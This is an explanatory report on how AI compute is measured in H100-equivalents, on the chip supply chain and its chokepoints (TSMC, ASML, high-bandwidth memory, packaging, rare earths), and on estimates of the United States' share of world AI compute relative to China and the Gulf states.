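# The US share of global AI compute and what it means for competition between states

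## What is AI compute, and how is it counted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run AI systems. Companies install these chips by the hundred thousand in data centres. Most of the world's supply is in the United States or belongs to American firms, although factories in Taiwan make nearly all the leading chips. The size of the American share, and what it gives the United States in competition with China and other states, depend first on what one counts.

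States care about compute in particular because they can count it and deny it to others. The other ingredients of AI spread easily, because researchers publish algorithms or take them to new employers, and anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters have been released. Chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, draw about as much power as a microwave oven running continuously, and sit in buildings large enough to study by satellite. Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman used satellite images to help count Amazon's chips in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025). A single company, TSMC, makes almost all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A government with leverage over a handful of firms can therefore block sales to a whole country. Losing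 access to chips also does more harm when they are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Both counts and controls are imperfect, because chip companies seldom publish exact sales, smugglers move chips, and customers abroad can rent chips without importing them.

### From the chip to the data centre

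An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To answer a question, a computer converts it into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the products, then repeats these last two steps through many layers. Each multiplication is simple, but there are an enormous number of them. Most can be done at the same time, so AI chips, which do thousands at once, finish far sooner than ordinary processors. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own AI chips, called TPU, Trainium and Ascend respectively.

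The largest models need far more than one chip. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server and stack servers in a rack; Nvidia's recent racks join 72 chips with links so fast that they work almost as one processor. Slower cables connect the racks into a cluster, which shares a data centre with cooling equipment and electrical transformers. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that most of the industry then used. Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, later reached the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, at a capital cost of $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it.

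### Training and inference

Training produces the model. The chips run huge amounts of text or other data through it, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust all the parameters slightly, and repeat. Each adjustment builds on the one before, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so a training run usually needs a great many chips close together for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for this at full rated speed, and nearly three months at a third of that speed. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 33% from longer runs and about 27% from better chips.

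Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. One request takes little compute, but a popular model receives a great many, and its operator can spread the work over many smaller sites. The heaviest new use is agentic inference, in which a model works through a task over many requests, often calling other software and delegating parts of the job to copies of itself. According to *Agentic inference*, a glossary entry by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, later requests often include much of what came before, so the chips have to hold a growing record in memory. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so a count of chips measures a country's capacity but not how it divides that capacity between the two.

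### Counting a mixed fleet

Engineers rate an AI chip by its peak number of arithmetic operations per second, often written FLOP/s. The rating depends on how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number, called the precision. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI. AI models still work well with less precise numbers, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. A fair comparison of two chips uses the same precision for both. It also uses what makers call the dense speed, because Nvidia often publishes a figure twice as high that applies only when half the parameters are zero.

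The most common unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e). In *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of shipments, Epoch AI calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak dense speed at 8 bits by that of the H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips of five kinds. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and its newer B300 at about 5,000 trillion, so one B300 counts as 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53 H100e. The same division gives the ratios for the other chips. No 8-bit rating is available for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so You and his colleagues assume it is about double the chip's 16-bit rating. The ratios and power ratings below follow Epoch AI's table of sales.

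| Chip | Rated 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | Chips in the fleet | H100e | B300e | Rated chip power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 624 | 0.315 | 40,000 | 12,600 | 4,990 | 16.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,910 | 14.0 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 5,000 | 2.527 | 10,000 | 25,270 | 10,000 | 14.0 |
| Google TPU v7 (2025) | 4,614 | 2.332 | 10,000 | 23,320 | 9,230 | 9.6 |
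| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 (estimate) | 0.768 | 20,000 | 15,360 | 6,080 | 14.0 |
| Whole fleet | | | 100,000 | 96,550 | 38,210 | 67.6 |

The B300-equivalent (B300e) measures compute in the same way as the H100e but uses the newer B300 chip as the reference. Dividing a figure in H100e by about 2.53 converts it to B300e, so a fleet of 96,550 H100e is also a fleet of 38,210 B300e. A country's percentage of the world's compute is the same in either unit.

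Developers often announce data centres in gigawatts of electrical power instead. The chips in this fleet are rated at 67.6 megawatts in total, but Epoch AI estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rating of its chips because servers, network equipment and cooling also need power. The fleet would therefore need about 135 megawatts, or 0.135 gigawatts. Converting gigawatts into H100e is less reliable, because chips differ in how much computing power they supply per watt. In the table, 14 megawatts of H100s supply 20,000 H100e, and 14 megawatts of B300s supply a quarter more. Real sites differ by at least as much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. New Carlisle, which Amazon filled with its own less efficient Trainium2 chips, supplies about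 0.64 million H100e per gigawatt.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

A chip's rated speed is its maximum, and the chip approaches it only if data reach the processor fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory can deliver data. AI chips have costly stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor to increase this rate.

Inference speed depends on memory bandwidth as well as calculating speed. When a request arrives, the chip first processes the whole of it at once, doing so much arithmetic for each parameter it fetches that calculating speed sets the pace. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and has to fetch the parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis'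 *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so it can fetch the whole model, and write a token for a single user, about 48 times a second. Each token takes only about two operations per parameter, so the processor could do the arithmetic for some 14,000 tokens a second and would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators recover much of this idle time by serving many users with each fetch, but every user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many they can serve at once.

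Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory (141 gigabytes, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second), so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of memory. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, yet it delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis. The mismatch is greater for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export rules. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, but its bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second exceeds the H100's. A count in H100e therefore gives little weight to a chip that is quite useful for generating answers.

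A fixed correction would not solve this, because the right balance depends on the job. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, whose need for calculation relative to memory bandwidth and capacity varies widely with the task and the model. Performance also depends on how chips work together. SemiAnalysis calculated from the specifications of two generations of Nvidia racks that the newer one should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar as the older. The measured gain, reported in *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, was as high as 2.31 times, largely because the extra memory allowed work to be divided better within the rack.

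In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the scores are in GB300 equivalents. The GB300 is the rack version of the B300, but these scores differ from B300e, which measures only calculating speed.

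The choice of measure makes a large difference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e in use at the end of that year could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work as the average H100e a year earlier. The newest systems presumably account for most of that gain. If so, a country with mostly older chips has a smaller share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100e, unless those chips have a lot of memory.

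The inference capacity of even one machine depends on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies cites a test in which Nvidia's new Vera Rubin rack produced about 48,900 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per request. With five requests, the same class of machine produced only 804 tokens a second in total, but 161 per request. An operator therefore has to trade total output against the speed of each answer. The H100e is a flawed measure, but anyone with a datasheet and a chip count can calculate it.

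### The size and growth of the world's stock

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if installation takes three months after the sale, or about 12 million if it takes six. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower end. AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York state.

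Statements about growth in AI compute mix up the total stock with quarterly additions. The stock is all the compute sold to date, and it tripled in 2025. Additions are what chip designers sell in a given quarter. Epoch AI finds that these have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. An older Epoch AI figure, a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, still circulates. It was presented as growth in total capacity, but Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly sales, and the 2023 surge pushes it up.

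The stock of compute can grow faster than annual additions for a while. If chip designers sell 100 units in the first year, 250 in the second and 625 in the third, sales grow 2.5 times each year. The stock goes from 100 to 350 to 975, growing 3.5 times and then 2.8 times. If sales keep growing at the same rate, the stock's growth rate keeps falling towards 2.5 times a year.

For competition between states, the speed of this growth matters more than the exact multiple. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. A country that started that year with 15% of the world's compute and bought nothing would end it with 5%, even if it kept all its chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected growth of two to three times for 2026 as well, bringing cumulative sales to between 40 and 60 million H100e by the end of the year. Google's TPU shipments alone totaled 2 million H100e in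 the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Crediting compute to a country

Measuring a country's share of AI compute requires a rule for assigning chips to countries. Suppose an American company owns 10,000 AI chips in a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of them to a Chinese firm. The chips count towards Malaysia's share if they are assigned by location, the US share if by ownership (where the owner is based), and China's share if by use (where the user is based).

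Each answer corresponds to a different kind of power. Malaysia can inspect the building or cut off its electricity. The United States can order the owner to end the lease. The Chinese firm gets to use the chips, and if it copies a finished model home before the lease ends, neither government can take the model away by switching them off.

Compute is much easier to count by location or ownership than by use. Customs records show where chips arrive, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them to estimate that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. Company accounts and disclosures give a fair idea of who owns the chips. Rental contracts would show who uses them, but these are mostly private, so published figures would probably count the chips in the Malaysian example as Malaysian or American, and hardly ever as Chinese.

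## Which countries make AI chips?

Making an AI chip takes firms in at least six countries. American companies design most AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all the leading ones, using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. Analysts call a step in this process a chokepoint when so few firms can do it that a government with authority over them can deny chips to others. Nvidia's B300 passes through several chokepoints before it reaches an American data centre.

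### Design, machines and materials

Nvidia designs the B300 in California but owns no factory that could make it. The chip has more than 200 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and software works out the layout and checks it. Most of this software comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, a US-based subsidiary of the German company Siemens. A competing software firm would have to match software developed over decades and get confidential data about the factory's manufacturing process, which manufacturers share with established software firms long before production starts. The other large chip designers, AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American, though Epoch AI notes that Amazon gets outside help with its Trainium chips, including from the Taiwanese firm Alchip.

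The factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Inside each machine, a laser turns tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin per second into a plasma that emits the light. Mirrors focus the light because glass lenses would absorb it.

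Much of this equipment is made outside the Netherlands. Zeiss, a German firm, supplies the optics, and Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, supplies parts of the light source. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI sovereignty is an illusion*, conclude that the Netherlands, Germany and the United States hold this chokepoint jointly and none can exploit it alone. However, any one of the three governments could stop production of new machines by withholding its country's part.

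ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with the technology until 2019. A newcomer might need less time because it would know that the method works, but it would have to replace ASML's suppliers as well as ASML itself. *The Machine Behind AI*, an anonymous online report, rates Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf as riskier points of failure than either TSMC or Nvidia, because nobody else can make their components.

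American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, make most of the machines for etching and deposition. Each country's share of the equipment market depends on how firms are assigned to countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a widely used map of the industry, assigns each firm to the country where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. It therefore counts Cymer as Dutch and Siemens EDA as German, although both do much of their work in the United States and must obey US law.

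Japan's strength is in materials, such as the light-sensitive coatings. In 2019 it restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals essential to chipmaking, a case that Liu and Turobov cite as a warning to governments that overlook their dependencies. Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan still granted some licences. Meanwhile, the Korean government paid domestic firms to develop alternatives. The restrictions showed that Japan could threaten a much larger industry, but they also gave its customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Japan lifted them in 2023.

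### Fabrication and memory

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. It took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC had 5.4% in the same ranking, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of chips, including cheap ones for cars and appliances. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% (85% to 95%) of world capacity for the processes that AI chips use, which the industry labels 5 nanometres and below.

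A competitor needs more than money to make leading-edge chips. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, and if each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips would survive them all. TSMC removes such errors by making many wafers, and it gets the orders because its error rate is low. Even TSMC needs years to repeat a known process at a new site. It announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. A new entrant would have to develop the process as well as build the factory. Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes, since both already run factories with EUV machines.

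The B300 also needs 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than twice as much as the H200. Only three companies make HBM in large amounts. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

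Makers build HBM by stacking about a dozen memory chips and joining them with thousands of tiny vertical connections, so one bad chip can ruin a stack. Designers such as Nvidia also test each new version before they accept it. In 2026 the market leader, SK Hynix, had trouble with data signals in its newest generation, HBM4, which delayed customers' approval and pushed mass production into the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The same article cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in that quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein derived both figures from regional export statistics, so they are rougher than company accounts.

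The lead can change quickly between firms that already make HBM, but total supply grows slowly. Counterpoint Research forecasts in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) that most of the large new memory factories will not start production until 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that customers have even offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had a 9% share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. That gives it a base for growth, but Counterpoint expects its share to come under more pressure as competitors ship expensive HBM4.

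### Packaging, and who gets the scarce parts

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Nearly all high-end AI chips need it. CoWoS was in short supply in late 2024 and early 2025, and it limited AI chip production more than any other input did.

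TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity quickly. It does not publish figures, but Epoch AI estimates from industry reports that capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026. Capacity grew nearly fivefold in those first two years, which suggests that packaging is the easiest of TSMC's chokepoints to widen, at least for a firm that already has the method.

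Some packaging may also be moving out of Taiwan. Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, according to 권, and HBM is usually shipped to where packaging takes place. For now, though, *The Machine Behind AI* is right that having three memory makers to choose from offers less security than it seems to, because their products all depend on TSMC's packaging and on an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

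Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component goes to the four largest American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It multiplies the number of chips each firm produced by the wafer area, packaging and memory that each chip needs, then divides by total supply. The consumption figures below cover all of 2025, and the cost figures cover only its last quarter.

| Component | Main suppliers | Share of world supply used by the four designers | Share of the four designers' component costs |
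|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processor wafers | TSMC | about 12% | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | over 90% | 15% |
| Other parts | Various | not estimated | 10% |

The four firms' share of packaging is the least certain figure. Epoch AI gives over 90% for the year, but its May 2026 explorer lists 80–85% after TSMC's expansion. Both can be roughly right, because the four firms took nearly all the packaging at the start of the year.

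TSMC's factories remain important despite the low figure for wafers. Phones, PCs and network equipment use most leading-edge wafers, so AI chip designers could get more in 2025 by outbidding those customers. They could not do this with HBM, because they already bought nearly all of it. A government that wanted its own AI chip in 2025 might have found wafers, at a price, but would have struggled to get HBM. Epoch AI expects memory to remain scarce through 2027, and wafers to become a more serious constraint as Nvidia's next generation of chips moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

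Chinese buyers reportedly stockpiled HBM ahead of new American export controls. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the controls closed that market. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, about 38% of the world's HBM that quarter went to buyers other than the four designers, which is consistent with stockpiling. That figure is a remainder, so it also includes any errors in the other estimates. Epoch AI does not track Huawei or other Chinese designers separately, and its data do not show how China uses the components it gets.

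About half of what the American designers spend on components goes to South Korea, because memory makes up 63% of component costs, according to Epoch AI, and Korean firms hold roughly 80% of the HBM market. TSMC's wafers account for only 13% of component costs, but the company has much more leverage than this share suggests because buyers have almost no alternative to it.

### From Taiwan and Mexico to the United States

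The last step is to mount the chips in servers and racks. Three Taiwanese firms, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, make most AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware, and all three are adding factories in the United States and Mexico. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) forecasts that nearly 2.8 million AI servers will ship in 2026, making up over 74% of a server market worth more than $624 billion.

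Server assembly for the American market has already moved from China to Taiwan and Mexico. China supplied 60.4% of US computer equipment imports in 2017 but only 2% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, Taiwan accounted for 36% of US server imports and Mexico for 34.5%, and Mexico moved ahead in the second quarter. These figures come from the bank Banamex, as reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. No other step in the supply chain has changed countries so completely in less than a decade, which suggests that server assembly is not much of a chokepoint.

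Mexico's rise as a server exporter has not reduced American dependence on Taiwan. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) reports that Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026 and imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan. If Mexican plants finished and re-exported all of those imports, they made up about a third of the value of Mexico's server exports. Taiwan's full contribution is probably larger, because chips and other parts can enter Mexico under different customs categories. Although customs records attribute the finished servers to Mexico, Banamex describes the country as an assembly platform close to the American market, with design and coordination still in Asia.

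Goods for AI infrastructure made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), which used a language model to sort thousands of customs categories. Imports of these goods grew by 73% from 2023 to 2025, while all other imports grew by 3%. Waugh's definition is broad. Processors, memory and other computing hardware make up only about half of the total, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), and the rest includes cooling, network and electrical equipment. Mexico is the largest supplier, partly because it makes so much of this other equipment.

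In December 2025, the United States imported more goods from Taiwan ($24.7 billion) than from China ($21.1 billion) for the first time in decades, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026). Total US goods imports reached a record $365 billion in October 2026, which *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links to the push to build AI.

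Trade data show the size of this flow better than its contents. The customs codes for AI hardware also cover ordinary computers, and some AI products fall under other codes. The United States and Taiwan also seem to count much the same goods but file them under different headings. According to tables in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, the United States recorded 2.3 times as much in imports of processing units from Taiwan in July 2025 as Taiwan recorded in exports, but the two countries' totals for the three main categories differ by only about 3%.

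### Positions held by firms and by territory

Foxconn's servers from Mexico are hard to assign to one country for the same reason as an American company's data centre in Malaysia, because the firm belongs to one country and the building is in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), published by the University of Cambridge's Bennett School in November 2026, therefore counts both ownership and location. It divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design to data centre capacity, and records who supplies each element across 47 countries and territories. A country holds a headquarters-linked position if one of its firms supplies an element, wherever production takes place, and a territorial position if the work is done within its borders, whoever owns the plant.

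Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one comes from Swiss territory. If one of those companies makes its component at a plant in Germany, Switzerland can tax the company, restrict its exports from Switzerland, or stop a foreign buyer from acquiring it. But Switzerland cannot send inspectors into the German plant or keep the plant open in a crisis.

Vietnam's own firms, by contrast, supply one element, while its territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for outside customers. The government can close a plant or cut its power, but it cannot make a foreign owner share its designs, and the owner may move to another country if the government demands too much. Vietnam's factories still matter a good deal to the United States, which bought $33.8 billion of computers and related equipment from the country in 2025, more than from any other country except Mexico and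 Taiwan (Opportimes, 2026).

The study counts an element only once if a country holds it in both ways, so Switzerland's total is nine or ten and Vietnam's is four or five. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of position proves that the government controls anything.

Japan holds 69 positions by this count, more than China and every other country except the United States, but its policy documents mention only three of them. Governments in general focus on a small part of the chain. In the 117 documents that the study reviewed, four elements, including public investment and technical standards, account for about a third of all references, while a third of the 137 elements are never mentioned.

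However, the number of positions a country holds is a poor measure of its power. A simple count gives EUV lithography, which has one supplier in the world, no more weight than an element with dozens. Japan ranks second because its firms take part in so many elements, but the Netherlands can do more damage with far fewer positions. Liu and Turobov partly address this by also considering how few suppliers each element has, which is closer to what a government needs to know before it makes or faces a threat.

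### China's hold on materials

China controls few of the chokepoints in advanced chipmaking, but it dominates the supply of several materials. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, and produces nearly all new gallium, which is used in power electronics and some specialised chips. It also supplies much of the world's germanium, which is used in optical fibre.

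China has used this position to respond to American restrictions. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. That October it announced wider rules that would have required foreign companies to get Chinese approval to sell some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It then suspended these rules until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

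A data centre uses such magnets in fans, pumps and disk drives, and the machines that make chips use them in precision motors. TradeIdea's *AI Depends on the Magnets Nobody Sees* (2026), a blog post, argues that China could delay American data centres without restricting chips, because a single missing cooling or electrical component can keep a site idle. The argument is plausible, but the post does not estimate how long the delay would last. AI companies need only a small part of the world's magnets and can outbid most other buyers, so car makers would probably run short first.

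China's advantage in rare earths also rests more on cost and scale than on secret knowledge. Other countries know how to refine them, and the Australian company Lynas already does so in Malaysia. But replacing China is slow. Japan helped finance Lynas after China cut rare earth shipments in 2010, yet more than a decade later Japan still bought most of its rare earths from China. For at least a few years, a Chinese cut-off could hurt as much as losing access to a technology that is harder to master.

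### Most of the compute, few of the factories

The United States has most of the world's AI compute and designs most of the chips, but it makes few of them. The Netherlands could stop the sale of new EUV machines, South Korea could cut off most of the memory supply, and Taiwan could halt nearly all production of leading AI processors. All three are small or middle-sized countries, and the United States would need at least several years to replace what any one of them supplies.

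Such a veto would be ruinous for the country that used it. TSMC's biggest AI customers are American, its factories need American tools and software, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. ASML cannot finish an EUV machine without parts from Cymer in San Diego. The United States has used this mutual dependence to press allies to join its export controls. It can do so because it supplies tools and designs and is also the largest buyer of AI chips.

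A veto would also stop only new deliveries, so American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. But the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a country receiving no new ones would soon fall behind.

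## How large is the US share of AI compute?

About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Estimates made by quite different methods are within a few percentage points of each other on the US share, but published estimates of China's share range from just over 5% to 15%. The ratio between the two countries therefore depends mostly on China's share. If the United States has 72%, its lead is 7 to 1 when China has 10%, and 14 to 1 when China has 5%. In the autumn of 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the advantage at 9 to 1. A projection published that December gives 11 to 1. All three ratios are consistent with the evidence.

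### A sample of known supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used automated Google searches, existing lists and company announcements to record the chips, owner, location and starting date of individual AI supercomputers. They included a system if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to training large models, and had at least 1% of the speed of the world's fastest AI supercomputer when it began operating. They calculated each system's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the chips' rated speed. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance, China 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. Britain, Germany and Japan, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

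These shares cover only the systems that the researchers could find. They estimate that their dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. When they checked it against chip production, it covered about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced up to 2025 and about 15% of the largest companies' stocks of AI chips. Coverage was much better for the most prominent machines, and the dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

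A small sample can still give accurate shares if it covers each country equally well, and Pilz and colleagues believe theirs is broadly representative. But the ratio is sensitive to this assumption. The dataset shows a US lead of 5 to 1. If the researchers were half as likely to find a Chinese system as an American one, the true lead was 2.5 to 1, and if they were twice as likely, it was 10 to 1.

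The dataset may understate or overstate the US share. Google uses its TPUs in its own data centres and rarely says how many it has installed, so the dataset misses most of them. Epoch AI later estimated that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If the dataset missed all of Google's chips but represented everything else perfectly, and all those chips were in the United States, the corrected shares would be about 81% for the United States and 11% for China. However, Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the figures include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues considered whether Chinese owners had become more secretive over time, and concluded that any such change had not affected the dataset's coverage.

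The 1% threshold affects smaller countries more. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, so a new site needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of them to be included. Many countries have cloud data centres below that size, which can still run AI models. The dataset therefore probably understates the rest of the world's share.

### China's 40% in 2022

In the same dataset, China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance fell from about 40% in early 2022 to about 15% three years later. Part of this apparent fall is probably due to which systems the researchers could find.

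Governments and universities usually announce their supercomputers, while companies often don't disclose theirs. Companies had 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80% by 2025. In early 2022, the world's known compute therefore still included many government and university machines, while American technology companies were already running large private clusters that they barely described. The total was also much smaller then, so one or two big Chinese machines could change the national shares considerably.

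Uneven coverage of this kind would not have to be extreme to produce the 40% figure. If China had 20% of the world's compute, but the researchers were about 2.7 times as likely to find a Chinese system as one elsewhere, China would appear to have 40%.

Sales figures also suggest a lower share for China. Nvidia told investors in August 2023 that China had historically accounted for 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. Nvidia sold most of the world's AI chips in those years, and Google owned almost all of the TPUs, the main alternative. China could have reached 40% only if Chinese-made chips had been far more common than they were. American export controls began in October 2022, and American companies started buying far more chips after the release of ChatGPT. China's share therefore probably did fall after 2022, but from a lower starting point than the dataset suggests.

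### Rankings that mislead

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of computers, lists the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. It is a poor guide to AI compute because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, it relies on voluntary submissions. To enter, an owner has to take the machine off other work and run a standard test. Publicly funded laboratories have reason to do this, but companies that need every chip for their customers do not. Colossus was the largest known AI supercomputer and never appeared on the list. Chinese operators have also largely stopped submitting their best machines.

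The test is also a poor measure of AI compute, because it times the solution of a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia has cut back the 64-bit circuits in its newer AI chips to make room for other circuits. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100e but, by Nvidia's own ratings, has only about 2% of the H100's 64-bit speed. A country that replaced all its H100s with B300s would therefore have much more AI compute but rank lower in the TOP500.

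Other rankings add planned data centres to working ones, which makes the Gulf states look like AI superpowers. The supercomputer dataset, which Epoch AI now maintains, includes planned sites and labels them as such. The largest planned site is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, with an estimated 20 million H100e. That is as much as chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The planned entries total more than 22 million H100e for the United Arab Emirates and about 7 million for Saudi Arabia.

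Some of this compute appears twice. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project, has its own entry that adds 2.5 million H100e, although it is part of the same 5-gigawatt campus. The Saudi company DataVolt has one entry for the first 300 megawatts of a site and another for the full 1.5 gigawatts.

The estimates are very rough, according to the dataset's notes, because they are based on little more than announced power and a completion year. For Abu Dhabi, the calculation assumes 4 million H100e per gigawatt, compared with OpenAI's 0.9 million at the end of 2025. Efficiency gains could explain much of the difference. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading systems improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, which would make them three to four times as efficient by 2030.

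The Abu Dhabi campus is planned for 2030, so it should be compared with the compute the world will have then, not with today's stock. If the world's compute doubled every year, which is slower than it has been growing, it would reach 640 million H100e by the end of 2030. The campus, if finished on time, would have about 3% of that, which would still be a large share for a country of the UAE's size.

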